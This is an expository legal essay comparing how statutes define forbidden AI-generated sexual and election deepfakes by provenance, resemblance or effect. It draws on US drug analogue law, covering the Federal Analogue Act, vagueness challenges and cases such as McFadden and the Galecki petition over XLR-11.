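# Regulating AI-generated content by what it shows or does rather than how it was made

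## Three ways to define forbidden content

Synthetic media are images, video or sound produced or altered with a computer. Most are harmless, but some show real people doing things they never did. Legislators have passed laws against the worst of these, especially fake sexual images. According to *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024), 21 US states had at least one law on sexual deepfakes of non-consenting adults by September 2024. Each law must define what it forbids, whether by where it came from, what it resembles, or what it does to people. Drug legislators faced the same choice earlier and have tried all three approaches.

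A man could make a realistic fake nude of a real woman by giving her photos to an AI image generator, or by using an ordinary editing program to put her face on another woman's body. The two pictures would look alike, and if he posted either one online under her name, viewers would believe the same false thing about her. A statute that bans intimate images "generated by artificial intelligence" would make him a criminal only if he used the image generator, but a statute that bans intimate images a reasonable viewer would take for real photographs would apply to both methods.

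*Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* (Mohlin, 2025) surveys the American criminal laws on such images and finds several that tie the crime to the word "deepfake" or to a particular technique. "Deepfake" comes from "deep learning", the kind of AI behind most current image generators. A court that reads the word in that sense could acquit someone who used Photoshop and pictures from the victim's social media page.

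### Provenance, resemblance, effect

A provenance test defines something in law by how it was made or where it came from. Under US hemp law, for example, cannabidiol can be legal hemp if it comes from a cannabis plant with no more than 0.3 percent THC, the plant's main intoxicant, but the same molecule from a plant with more THC counts as marijuana. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* applies a provenance test to content. Its ban on "materially deceptive media" near an election covers only an image, recording or video "produced by artificial intelligence".

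That phrase needs its own definition. Michigan's definition, quoted in CSG Midwest's *Michigan, Minnesota laws ban ‘deep fakes’ in election campaigns* (2024), covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A fake photograph is not obviously any of these. A prosecutor could argue that image generators work by prediction, and would probably win, but that argument has nothing to do with whether the picture deceived anyone.

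Some provenance tests depend on the source images rather than the tool. Mohlin notes that Iowa and Virginia require the fake to have been made from the victim's own image. New York requires it to have been made with an image of someone else or a computer-generated image. The two men in the example would meet either requirement, since each combined the woman's photos with a body that was not hers. A picture that a model generated from a written description, without a photo of her, would probably fall outside the Iowa and Virginia laws however closely it resembled her.

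A resemblance test depends on how closely a thing matches something else. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 applies one to unlisted drugs whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned drug. California applies one to intimate images that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are authentic, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 defines "digital forgery" in much the same way. Florida's law requires resemblance to an identifiable person rather than to an authentic photograph. It covers pictures that give that person somebody else's nude body, or a computer-generated one, and does not require that the result fool anyone. A crude fake can therefore fall inside Florida's definition but outside California's.

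An effect test defines what is forbidden by what it does to a person's body or to what people believe. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 applies to any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in someone who takes it, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol. Among content laws, Williams describes a Georgia statute that applies only when posting the image amounts to harassment or causes the depicted person financial loss, and serves no legitimate purpose of that person. In *Lawful but Awful*, a study of 151 national laws and other instruments on false information online, Chesterman (2025) gives the reasoning behind such tests, arguing that the problem is usually how information affects the world and that a statement should not be targeted merely because it is untrue. As an example of a definition that ignored effects, the article notes that Singapore's Media Literacy Council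 once listed satire as an example of fake news and had to issue a correction.

Effect and intent are easy to confuse. Hawaii punishes disclosing a sexual fake with intent to substantially harm the person depicted, or as revenge. That clause concerns the defendant's purpose, but the injury can be just as bad whatever the purpose. Williams reports that many people who make sexual deepfakes of celebrities say they do it out of admiration, and critics of intent clauses worry that courts will accept this explanation.

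Legislators often combine the tests. Michigan's election law applies only if AI produced the item, a reasonable viewer would believe it, and distributing it is reasonably likely to harm a candidate and to change votes by deception. Because the prosecutor must prove every element, a hand-edited video is not a crime under this section even if it deceives voters across the state and changes the result.

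One fix is to broaden the definition of how the content was made so that it also covers people who edit images by hand. The Colorado General Assembly (2025) defined both "generative AI" and "image editing software" in its act on intimate digital depictions. Indiana's law extends to images that someone creates or modifies with any software program, AI, application or "other digital editing tools". This closes the gap, but under a definition as broad as Indiana's, how an image was made hardly limits what the law covers. Mohlin's example is a cartoon by David Levine that *The Nation* printed in 1984, showing Henry Kissinger naked and having sex with a figure whose head is the globe. Mohlin argues that the cartoon would fit Indiana's definition if Levine had drawn it on a computer.

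### Notice, enforcement and speech

Defendants and trade associations challenge definitions like these in court under a few doctrines of US constitutional law. One is void for vagueness, which comes from the guarantee of due process. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court has called the guidance requirement the more important of the two. Judges presume that a law is valid, and hard cases at the margin are not enough to strike it down. If a court can cure the vagueness by reading the law narrowly, it is supposed to do that first.

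A defendant can bring a vagueness challenge in two forms. In an as-applied challenge, the defendant argues that the law was too unclear about their own conduct. Courts prefer this form. The Congressional Research Service lists a prosecution over a drug "substantially similar" to a controlled one, in which the court held the law vague as applied because scientists did not agree on whether the substance was chemically analogous. The law stayed in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, the defendant argues that the statute itself is too vague. Successful facial challenges include one against a loitering ban that defined loitering as remaining in a place "with no apparent purpose", and one against a law that punished anyone who "treats contemptuously" the US flag.

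In 2015 the Supreme Court also struck down, on its face, a sentencing clause about crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury to others. Like an effect test, the clause depended on what conduct might do, but judges had to apply it to an imagined ordinary version of each crime. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did, as an effect test for images normally would.

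The predictability of these rulings is disputed. Johnson (2023), in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that the official test hardly explains the outcomes of the Supreme Court's vagueness cases. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, notes that the Court must first decide how strictly to apply the test, because it tolerates more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. The Court applies the test strictly to speech laws. The usual reason, given in the First Amendment encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University, is that speakers facing an unclear law will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to.

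Overbreadth is a separate doctrine and applies only to speech. A clear law can still be overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately forbid. The doctrine is odd because it lets defendants challenge a law for punishing other people's speech. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by selling them a nonexistent path to citizenship through "adult adoption". He argued that the federal ban on "encouraging or inducing" illegal residence punished so much protected speech by other people that nobody could be convicted under it, though he did not claim that the Constitution protected his own sales talk.

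Ordinarily a defendant could make neither half of that argument. Litigants usually cannot assert the rights of third parties, and someone who attacks a statute on its face must normally show that no set of circumstances exists in which it would be valid. Courts relax both requirements for speech because people who fear prosecution keep quiet, and so never become defendants who could show that the law is invalid as applied to them. The public also loses what they would have said. Courts therefore let a defendant bring the challenge even if the law could validly punish that defendant's own speech.

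The Court still calls the remedy "strong medicine." A law's unconstitutional applications must be realistic and must far outweigh its lawful ones. Hansen lost because the majority read "encourage" and "induce" in their narrow criminal-law sense of soliciting or assisting a crime, which meant the law covered little protected speech. He could not point to one prosecution for protected expression in the 70 years since Congress had enacted the clause's predecessor.

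More recent challengers have had trouble with that comparison. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent back two cases about state social media laws because the lower courts had looked mainly at services like Facebook's News Feed and had not assessed what else the laws might cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a briefing on that decision, quotes the Court's remark that its standards make facial challenges "hard to win". In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to an Ohio law on children's social media accounts in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, with the three judges writing separately. The plaintiff, a trade association of large platforms, had brought both an ordinary facial challenge and an overbreadth challenge, according to Internet Cases' *Ohio children's social media law upheld on appeal*.

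Scienter, the state of mind the prosecution must prove, can save a vaguely worded law, because someone who knew their conduct was unlawful can hardly claim they lacked notice. Many statutes do not require knowledge of unlawfulness. In Michigan, the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the media falsely represented a person and intended it to deceive voters. This requirement protects people who share a clip believing it is real, but it leaves unclear what "produced by artificial intelligence" covers.

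### Rules and standards

Lawyers already describe part of this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice as one about when to work out what the law requires. A rule costs more to create because lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts. A standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it or a court has to apply it, because a judge or jury settles its content afterwards. Frequent conduct therefore tends to favour a rule, which has to be drafted only once, while rare and varied conduct tends to favour a standard. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn it cheaply.

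The three tests do not line up neatly with the division between rules and standards. A resemblance test can be a standard, such as "substantially similar," or a rule, such as a class definition that bans every drug in a family by describing the family's chemical features. "Generated by AI" looks like a rule, and it works as one for a picture straight out of an image generator. But ordinary editing programs now include generative tools, and a man who pastes a face by hand and then lets the software repair the neckline has used AI for some of the picture. A jury would have to decide how much AI is enough, and a rule is supposed to avoid that kind of after-the-fact judgment.

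### Whether to name the technology

The usual advice on technology law is to avoid naming specific technologies, and the history of deepfake statutes gives some support for this. Delaware's definition mentions "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". Generative adversarial networks, which train one model to produce fakes and another to detect them, were the original method for deepfakes. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, have since overtaken them. Mohlin warns that a court could interpret "other digital technology" by the example before it, so that the phrase covers other deep-learning methods but not simple editing or future methods. RAINN's *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Laws*, advice to state legislators from an American organisation against sexual violence, avoids the problem by covering content made with "artificial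 intelligence or other technologies".

Another argument is based on harm. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that generative AI has changed the scale and speed of familiar harms but not their nature, and proposes basing policy on consent and intent. On this view, the same law should cover a hand-edited nude and an AI-generated one because the woman depicted consented to neither.

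Doubts about technology-neutral drafting are almost as old as the advice to use it. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) critically examined the maxim as one of several policy one-liners. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that its supporters used it in several different senses and questioned whether it is "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". Bennett Moses (2007) made the more damaging argument that neutral wording may treat existing technologies properly but does not cope with change, and that a legal system needs institutions to keep the law up to date.

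Bennett Moses's concession is enough for the fake nude, because Photoshop and image generators both already exist. Over a longer period the objection has force, even against statutes that mention no machine. The test "a reasonable viewer would believe it" depends on how much people trust photographs. If fakes become so common that reasonable viewers doubt every sexual image of a public figure, a law with that wording will cover fewer images even though no one has amended it.

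Neutral wording can also reach too far. Texas originally defined a "deep fake video" as one made with intent to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Mohlin points out that this arguably covers Kanye West's 2016 video for "Famous", in which nude wax models of celebrities lie in a bed, even though no software altered anyone's likeness. A provenance element would have excluded the video. The best argument for including one is that it narrows the law, which helps against an overbreadth challenge. But it is a crude limit, since plenty of satire is now AI-generated and could still be covered.

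### Why compare with drugs

Drug law has long had to deal with people who study its definitions to get round them. When a government bans a molecule by listing it, a chemist can alter it slightly and sell the new compound until that is listed too. This is called substitution, a move to a product that serves the same purpose but falls just outside the legal definition. Makers of synthetic media can do it at least as cheaply. They can change models, go back to editing by hand or, in some places, add a caption. Louisiana excludes from its definition of a deepfake any recording with a clear disclosure, visible throughout, that it does not show a real event. Florida's legislators anticipated this and wrote that a disclaimer is no defence.

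The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug acts on the body, and a laboratory can often measure the result, while a picture causes harm through what viewers believe and how they then treat the person in it. Selling a pill is also not speech, so the seller of a new stimulant can usually argue in a US court only that the law was unclear about his own product. The maker of a fake image can argue that the statute threatens other people's speech, such as cartoons.

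## The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main US drug law, a drug becomes a "controlled substance" when Congress or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) puts it on one of five schedules. Schedule I, which has the strictest controls, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025), the DEA must ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an evaluation that weighs eight factors, make its own findings and consider public comments before it lists a drug permanently, a process that can take years. The DEA can list a drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard, but only after 30 days' notice and for at most three years.

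Much could go wrong in that time, as it did with MDMA, or ecstasy. Dealers turned to it in the early 1980s because it was unlisted but had effects similar to those of MDA, a listed drug. *United States v. Carlson* (Logan, 1996), a federal appeals court opinion about one smuggling ring, describes what happened next. The DEA proposed listing MDMA in 1984. An administrative law judge heard 33 witnesses over nine days and recommended Schedule III, a less restrictive category, but the head of the DEA disagreed and put it on Schedule I in November 1986. A court threw out that listing the next year because the DEA had relied improperly on the lack of FDA approval. MDMA came off the schedule in January 1988 and went back on in March. By then the ring was making 20 kilograms a month in Mexico, where it had moved its laboratory in 1985, when a temporary ban first made the drug illegal in the United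 States.

Congress passed the Analogue Act in October 1986, partly because of MDMA. The Senate Judiciary Committee had reported that underground chemists were staying ahead of the authorities by slightly altering banned molecules and selling the results lawfully. The law also covered MDMA during a gap in its own listing. Logan held that the drug had automatically become an analogue when the court threw the listing out, so the smugglers could not claim it had been legal during the gap.

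### What the prosecution must prove

The definition, in section 802(32)(A) of title 21 of the US Code, has three clauses. Under clause (i), the substance's chemical structure, meaning which atoms its molecules contain and how they are joined, must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on Schedule I or II. Under clause (ii), its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the central nervous system must be substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug. Clause (iii) covers a substance that a particular person "represents or intends" to have such an effect. Under section 813, courts must treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption".

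Clause (i) is a resemblance test. Clause (ii) tests a substance's effect by comparing it with that of a listed drug, and the words "or greater than" prevent a seller from arguing that his product is too strong to count. Clause (iii) depends on what the seller claimed or intended, so the same powder could meet it when sold by a dealer who compares it to cocaine but not when sold by a chemical supplier who makes no such comparison.

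The Act's requirement that a substance be intended for human consumption protects people who have an ordinary use for a chemical. One appeals court gave the example of growing crystals. Many sellers try to avoid the Act by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet, but juries do not have to believe the label. A Florida company called Zencense sold smokable synthetic cannabis as "potpourri" and told its staff to speak of aromas instead of flavours. To show that the product was meant to be smoked, the government pointed out that the company's customers were smoke shops and that its prices were about 90 times those of ordinary potpourri. Florida addresses the same tactic in its statute on fake nudes, under which a disclaimer is no defence.

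### Structure, effect, or both

The three clauses are joined by a single "or" before the last, which in ordinary English would make each clause enough by itself. Prosecutors took this position in a case about AET, an old antidepressant. Babcock (1992), a federal trial judge in Colorado, rejected it in *United States v. Forbes*. He thought the grammar was ambiguous at best, because clauses (ii) and (iii) both begin with "which" and can be read as adding to clause (i). The government's reading also had absurd results. If effect alone were enough, concentrated caffeine would be an analogue, since it is a stimulant. If a claim alone were enough, a man who passed off powdered sugar as cocaine would be guilty of selling an analogue.

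The drafting history supported the same reading. An earlier House bill had the same three clauses with the word "and" after the first, and the committee's report gave coffee as its example of a stimulant that the bill would not cover. Congress dropped the "and" from the final text, and Babcock could find no explanation for the change.

Later courts have mostly agreed that prosecutors must prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, actual or claimed. The Supreme Court has never decided the point. In a 2015 analogue case, the government accepted this reading for the purposes of that case, and the Court assumed it was correct. The statute's wording still misleads people. For example, the 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing joins the two parts with "or".

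The Act requires both parts, so it doesn't cover a molecule with a quite different structure that gives the same high as a banned drug. But the comparison can be to a different banned drug for each part. In *United States v. Demott* (2018), a federal appeals case from New York decided by the Second Circuit, prosecutors compared two stimulants to methcathinone in structure and to both methcathinone and MDMA in effect. The defendants called this a hybrid theory and said it showed how arbitrary the law was. The judges replied that each clause refers separately to "a controlled substance", and nothing in the text requires it to be the same one.

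### A prosecution from purchase to verdict

Stephen McFadden was a construction foreman and furniture salesman on Staten Island. According to his brother, a federal law enforcement agent, he began selling "aromatherapy" products after seeing similar ones sold openly in the neighbourhood. The products were "bath salts", synthetic stimulants in powder form. One customer, Lois McDaniel, owned a video rental store in Charlottesville, Virginia. She paid him $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70 a gram.

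According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. McFadden* (Keenan, 2014), the Charlottesville police sent an informant in July 2011 to buy some of the products. The next month they confronted McDaniel, who agreed to order more from McFadden while they recorded her calls. On the recordings, McFadden discussed how strong the products were and how long the high lasted, and compared them to cocaine and methamphetamine. The DEA collected the packages from FedEx and identified three drugs in them, MDPV, methylone and 4-MEC, none of which was on a schedule at the time.

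In October 2011 the DEA temporarily listed MDPV and methylone. McFadden destroyed his stock of both as soon as he heard and refused to sell them to an undercover agent, but he went on shipping 4-MEC until his arrest in February 2012. He had been checking the list of banned drugs on the DEA's website, which both sides later agreed had no warning about analogues at the time. McFadden thought he was complying with the law, but to a prosecutor it looked like he was substituting one drug for another.

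The trial lasted four days and was mostly about whether the three drugs were analogues. The government called Thomas DiBerardino, a DEA chemist, to testify about their chemical structure. He laid flat diagrams of 4-MEC and MDPV over one of methcathinone, and a diagram of methylone over one of ecstasy. He told the jury that all five molecules share a core called phenethylamine and that their differences are "on the periphery".

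To prove the drugs' effects, the government called Cassandra Prioleau, a DEA drug science specialist. She testified that 4-MEC and MDPV would act on the central nervous system much as methcathinone does, and methylone much as ecstasy does. On cross-examination she conceded that methylone generally has only about half the stimulant effect of ecstasy, though she said the two were equal at a maximum dose. Toby Sykes, a former methamphetamine addict who had bought bath salts from McDaniel's store, testified that they were far more potent than methamphetamine.

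The defence's only expert, Matthew Lee, a family doctor and pharmacist, criticised the methods of both DEA witnesses. He testified that MDPV and methcathinone are not similar in structure, that methylone does not act like ecstasy, and that nobody had enough data to say how 4-MEC and MDPV compare with methcathinone in humans. He gave no explicit opinion on whether methylone is similar in structure to ecstasy, or 4-MEC to methcathinone.

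The jury convicted McFadden on all nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to 33 months. On appeal he asked the court to prefer Lee's evidence. Keenan refused because weighing expert testimony is the jury's job, not an appeals court's. The court did not have to decide whether methylone, the weakest of the government's three comparisons, was an analogue. Every count that mentioned it also mentioned MDPV or 4-MEC, so the convictions would stand without it.

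Under the Act, jurors without scientific training decide, as a question of fact, whether one molecule is substantially similar to another. This is harder than applying most resemblance tests. Jurors can look at a fake photograph to judge whether it would fool a reasonable viewer, but in an analogue case they see only a drawing of the molecule and have to take an expert's word for which parts of the drawing matter.

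### The vagueness challenges

The Colorado case in which Babcock ruled on the meaning of "or" is also the best-known successful vagueness challenge to the Act. It concerned AET, a drug that Upjohn developed in 1960 and sold as an antidepressant until doctors found that it was toxic to some patients. The public could still buy AET from two chemical manufacturers, and Damon Forbes and his co-defendants allegedly ordered it by mail from one of them. Prosecutors charged them with distributing an analogue of DMT and DET, two hallucinogens on Schedule I.

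The government's own chemists disagreed about whether AET was substantially similar to both drugs. Frank Sapienza of the DEA testified that it was, because all three belong to the tryptamine family. Roger Ely, also of the DEA, testified that it was not, because AET has a different type of amine group, the part of the molecule that contains nitrogen. Two pharmacologists from the University of Colorado agreed with Ely. Sapienza conceded that reputable scientists disagree even about how to compare structures.

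Forbes had also obtained a DEA report showing that in 1990 the same federal prosecutors' office had declined to charge him over AET, relying on Ely's view. Two years later the office charged him for the same conduct. Babcock found that nothing had changed in between except the prosecutors and the chemists they chose. He also noted that the Act, as courts then understood it, did not require a defendant to know of the similarity, so guilt would depend entirely on a "battle of the experts". He held the definition void as applied to AET and dismissed the case.

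After failing in court to have AET treated as a controlled substance, the government listed it as one. Erowid's *AET Legal Status*, a page from a US drug information organisation, dates the emergency listing to March 1993 and the permanent one to September 1994.

Other courts have treated the ruling as a one-off. Logan distinguished it in the MDMA case, where nobody disputed that MDMA resembles MDA. Experts did disagree in a harder case from Virginia in 2003, in which Richard Klecker had sold a hallucinogen known as Foxy that prosecutors called an analogue of DET. The government's witnesses compared structural diagrams. Klecker's expert compared the molecules' weight, shape and proportions of different atoms, and found significant differences.

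In *United States v. Klecker*, Wilkins (2003) upheld the convictions for the same appeals court that later heard McFadden's case. He thought the danger of arbitrary enforcement was easy to dismiss, since the government must prove similar structure, similar effect and an intention that people consume the drug. He found the question of fair notice "closer", and decided it on the diagrams of Foxy and DET. He thought any sensible person who compared them would have seen that Foxy "might be regarded as a DET analogue", especially a seller who meant people to take it as a hallucinogen.

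That notice warns the seller only that a jury might convict him. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the Colorado ruling on the chemistry alone, because Foxy and AET both share a tryptamine core with the same banned drug. The main difference was the evidence of official disagreement. Forbes could show that the DEA's chemists had split and that prosecutors had once let him go. He knew this only because he had obtained the documents while fighting a separate state prosecution, and few defendants will have that chance. Klecker's indictment also covered a drug called AMT, which allegedly resembled AET, by then a banned drug itself.

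McFadden also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Act was too vague. He pointed out that it contains no list of banned drugs and that he had tried to find out what was illegal. Keenan answered that a list would defeat the Act's purpose, since chemists could create new drugs faster than officials could list them. His attempts to learn what was illegal did not help him because ignorance of the law is no excuse. The Eighth Circuit also rejected a vagueness challenge from a defendant named Wolfe, and upheld a ruling that barred him from arguing that he had relied on a lawyer's advice.

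In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about "serious potential risk" as too vague, which gave defendants in analogue cases new hope. But judges had applied that clause to an imagined ordinary version of a crime, whereas a jury in an analogue case considers an actual substance. In 2018 the Second Circuit acknowledged that "substantially similar" involves some uncertainty but noted that the law is full of such qualitative standards. The defendants argued that they could not have known how their drugs compared with listed ones because nobody had published controlled tests on humans. The judges thought an ordinary person could recognise a similar high without such tests.

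The next year, a defendant in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Lawton* argued that the Act was vague as applied to the stimulant alpha-PVP because the drug was not similar to a listed one under any workable definition. The court treated this as a complaint about the evidence with "a constitutional gloss". When experts disagree about whether a molecule is similar enough, the jury decides. Since *Lawton*, it has been hard to see what that court would accept as a vagueness problem.

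### What the defendant must know

The trial judge told jurors that to convict McFadden, they had to find that he knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effect and intended people to consume it. They did not have to find that he knew anything about its chemistry or legal status. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this instruction was inadequate, because the Controlled Substances Act punishes people who "knowingly" distribute a controlled substance, and the same requirement applies to an analogue, which counts as one.

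Prosecutors can meet the knowledge requirement in two ways. They can prove that the defendant knew his product was controlled, under the schedules or the Analogue Act, even if he did not know what it was. For example, a courier may know that the white powder in his bag is on the schedules but not which drug it is. They can also prove that the defendant knew the features that make the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court compared this to a man who knows he is selling heroin but does not know that heroin is illegal.

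Chief Justice Roberts did not accept the comparison. Everyone knows that heroin is a controlled substance, but he asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is one. The answer is hydrocodone. In his view, a defendant needs to know that the substance is controlled, and he may know what it is without knowing that.

McFadden argued that the Act would be too vague unless prosecutors always had to prove that the defendant knew the features that make a substance an analogue. The Supreme Court replied that the statute was unambiguous and that a knowledge requirement in any case reduces vagueness. Such a requirement narrows what the law prohibits and limits prosecutors' discretion, because they cannot convict someone who did not know what he was handling. The Court added that if "substantially similar" were itself indeterminate, McFadden's stricter rule would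 not fix that.

Lower courts have often cited this passage as if it had settled the question. The Ninth Circuit (2015) relied on it within months, in a case where it also let drug users testify about how the alleged analogues compared with cocaine and methamphetamine. But McFadden had asked the justices to review only the jury instruction, not his vagueness claim, so they did not need to decide whether the similarity test was clear enough. The Second Circuit itself noted in a footnote that, under the second method of proof, a jury can convict someone who reasonably believed his product was legal. The knowledge required by that method gives a person little warning that he is breaking the law, though requiring it does protect a courier who thinks he is carrying bath crystals.

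McFadden's case went back to the appeals court, which had to decide whether the faulty instruction had made a difference. Keenan (2016), in *United States v. McFadden*, considered both methods of proving knowledge. The evidence that McFadden knew the drugs were controlled was not overwhelming, since he had avoided listed drugs and dumped his stock when the list changed. The evidence that he knew their features was overwhelming from 25 August 2011, when he discussed MDPV and 4-MEC by name and described his blends in the first recorded call. The court upheld six convictions and sent back three that were for shipments before that call.

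His checks of the DEA website suggested that he thought he was obeying the law, but they also showed that he knew enough chemistry to compare his products with the names on the schedules. Keenan used them as evidence of both. A seller who had never looked would have been harder to convict in this way.

Few sellers reveal this much on a recorded line, and prosecutors have looked for an easier way to prove knowledge of structure. One way is to have the judge tell jurors that they may infer it from the defendant's knowledge of the drug's effects. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, ruled in *United States v. Makkar* (2015) that the trial judge should not have given this instruction. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. Felman, Yanes and Breslow, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote his reasoning that, as a matter of "common experience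 and logic", jurors cannot rationally infer a similar structure from a similar effect, let alone find it proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Knowing a drug's effects does not mean knowing its chemical structure. Caffeine and cocaine are both stimulants, but a person who knows that both keep people awake has learned nothing about either molecule. If knowledge of structure could be inferred from knowledge of effects, proof that a dealer knew his product got people high would satisfy both elements.

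Gorsuch's objection seems right, although the opposing view has some support. In the AET case, experts for both parties agreed that drugs with similar structures tend to have similar effects, and Babcock took similar effects as some indication of similar structure. The Seventh Circuit had allowed, but not required, jurors to draw the inference about knowledge. But the chemists' generalisation about molecules does not show what a shopkeeper knew. Gorsuch's objection does make the Act harder to enforce against people who sell these products over a counter.

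### XLR-11 and the Galecki petition

In a 2024 petition for Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie, the owners of Zencense, Felman and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to hold the Act vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid. The men had followed the schedules closely. Products like theirs usually contained JWH-018 until the DEA listed it in March 2011. The industry then switched to AM-2201, and to XLR-11 when Congress moved to ban AM-2201 in July 2012. Prosecutors treated XLR-11 as an analogue of JWH-018 and charged the pair over sales made before that July.

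The two molecules share a structure called an indole, which is common in medicines and in nature. JWH-018 also has a naphthalene group, two fused rings of carbon. XLR-11 has a three-carbon ring in its place, and a fluorine atom where JWH-018 has hydrogen. Gregory Dudley, who chaired the chemistry department at West Virginia University, told the jury that the change of ring was significant and that chemists outside the case agreed the two structures were not substantially similar. Arthur Berrier, who had worked on analogue decisions as a senior research chemist at the DEA, testified that he had told the agency the same thing while he was there.

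The prosecution's chemist, Greg Endres, thought the substances were similar but said that he used his own criteria and that reasonable chemists would disagree. Another DEA chemist, Daniel Willenbring, agreed with his conclusion but used different criteria. In closing, the prosecutor told jurors that they, not the chemists, should decide the chemistry. The judge told them that "substantially similar" had its everyday meaning. The jury convicted, and the judge imposed the 20-year minimum sentence for a related charge of running a continuing criminal enterprise. Before sentencing, he voiced serious concerns that a seller may not know he is breaking the law until the jury decides that he has.

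From this record the petition argued, first, that the law did not give fair notice. An ordinary person who asked a chemistry professor about XLR-11 would probably have heard that it was not an analogue, so the law rewarded "poor and uneducated guesswork". Second, it argued that Congress had left the making of criminal law to prosecutors, who chose which molecules to pursue without publishing a list, and to juries, who settled each one by standards that nobody would ever see. Felman and colleagues also criticized the appeals court for accepting a common core as sufficient where the remaining differences did not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics, including its effect. On their reading this merged the structure test into the effect test, much the same mistake that Gorsuch had found in the Tenth Circuit's case.

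Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) defended the conviction in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. They read the Act as requiring two molecules to share most of their arrangement of atoms and bonds, and pointed to expert evidence that XLR-11 and JWH-018 have the same atoms in the same places across a larger shared core, the acylindole. They argued that the effect requirement also limits what juries can convict for. They added that these defendants had little basis to complain about notice, because the defendants kept secret storage units and knew that customers smoked the product, and Ritchie had told a shop owner that it would "knock you out for a couple of hours on the floor".

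Ritchie's conduct was more mixed than that. The day after agents searched the company's Nevada warehouse, he gave a DEA agent a tour of its Florida premises and handed over samples and laboratory reports. The agent, who had not heard of XLR-11, told Ritchie he seemed to be taking the steps needed to stay within the law. The government's argument is still a good answer to the claim of unfair surprise, but it is a poor answer to the claim of arbitrary enforcement because it does not explain why two juries reached different verdicts on the same product. Prosecutors in Texas charged The Gas Pipe, a retailer that sold Zencense products containing XLR-11, and the jury acquitted on every Analogue Act charge.

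The government also told the Supreme Court that the issue was losing importance, since XLR-11 had been on the schedules for more than a decade, and that the case was not ready for review while the men awaited resentencing. It asked the justices to leave in place the appeals court's ruling upholding the convictions under the Act.

### One molecule at a time

The Act has survived in court, but it has been awkward to use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department considers analogue prosecutions more fact-intensive and burdensome than cases about listed drugs. Laboratory identification settles the chemistry for a listed drug, but for an analogue, prosecutors also need experts on both structure and effect. Some synthetic drugs still fall outside the Act because their effects are unpredictable or imitate more than one class of drug. Brisson (2020), in the *Syracuse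 Law Review*, discusses difficulties including sellers' adaptability and the need to prove each case individually, and recommends banning classes of synthetic drugs.

The dispute between experts can start again after a conviction, because federal sentencing guidelines set the punishment for a drug they do not mention by its similarity to a known one. McAvoy (2017), a federal judge in New York, described a methylone case to the US Sentencing Commission. The defendant hired an expert to address which drug methylone most resembled, the government responded, and the judge then obtained a report from an independent chemist.

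Despite this effort, the answers are inconsistent. Hacker, Green and colleagues (2015), in *Brief of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers as Amicus Curiae*, compare two trials over 1,4-butanediol, a chemical that the body turns into the depressant GHB. One jury found that it was an analogue of GHB, and another found that it was not. The brief was written to help McFadden, but the verdicts are a matter of record. Together with the split over XLR-11, they show that one seller can go to prison for a substance while another seller of the same substance does not.

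The judges have not agreed on a method either. Wilkins looked at diagrams. The Eleventh Circuit accepted as evidence of similarity that GBL, which has no effect on the body by itself, quickly becomes GHB once swallowed. The Second Circuit relied on both appearance and conversion in an earlier case, then held in 2019 that prosecutors need not prove conversion. A group of independent scientists tried to write a common method but disbanded without agreeing on criteria. In one trial, a prosecution expert admitted that such judgments were "a gut level thing". The Fourth Circuit, which heard the McFadden and Klecker appeals, nonetheless allows experts to tell juries that two structures are substantially similar.

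Standards often become easier to apply as rulings build up, because later courts can draw on earlier decisions. This happens little under the Analogue Act because similarity is a question of fact. A verdict on XLR-11 in Nevada does not bind a jury in Texas, so the next prosecutor has to hire chemists again. In Kaplow's terms, the public pays the high cost of applying a standard in each case and never gets a rule. That might be tolerable for rare conduct, but sellers of synthetic drugs bring out new compounds all the time.

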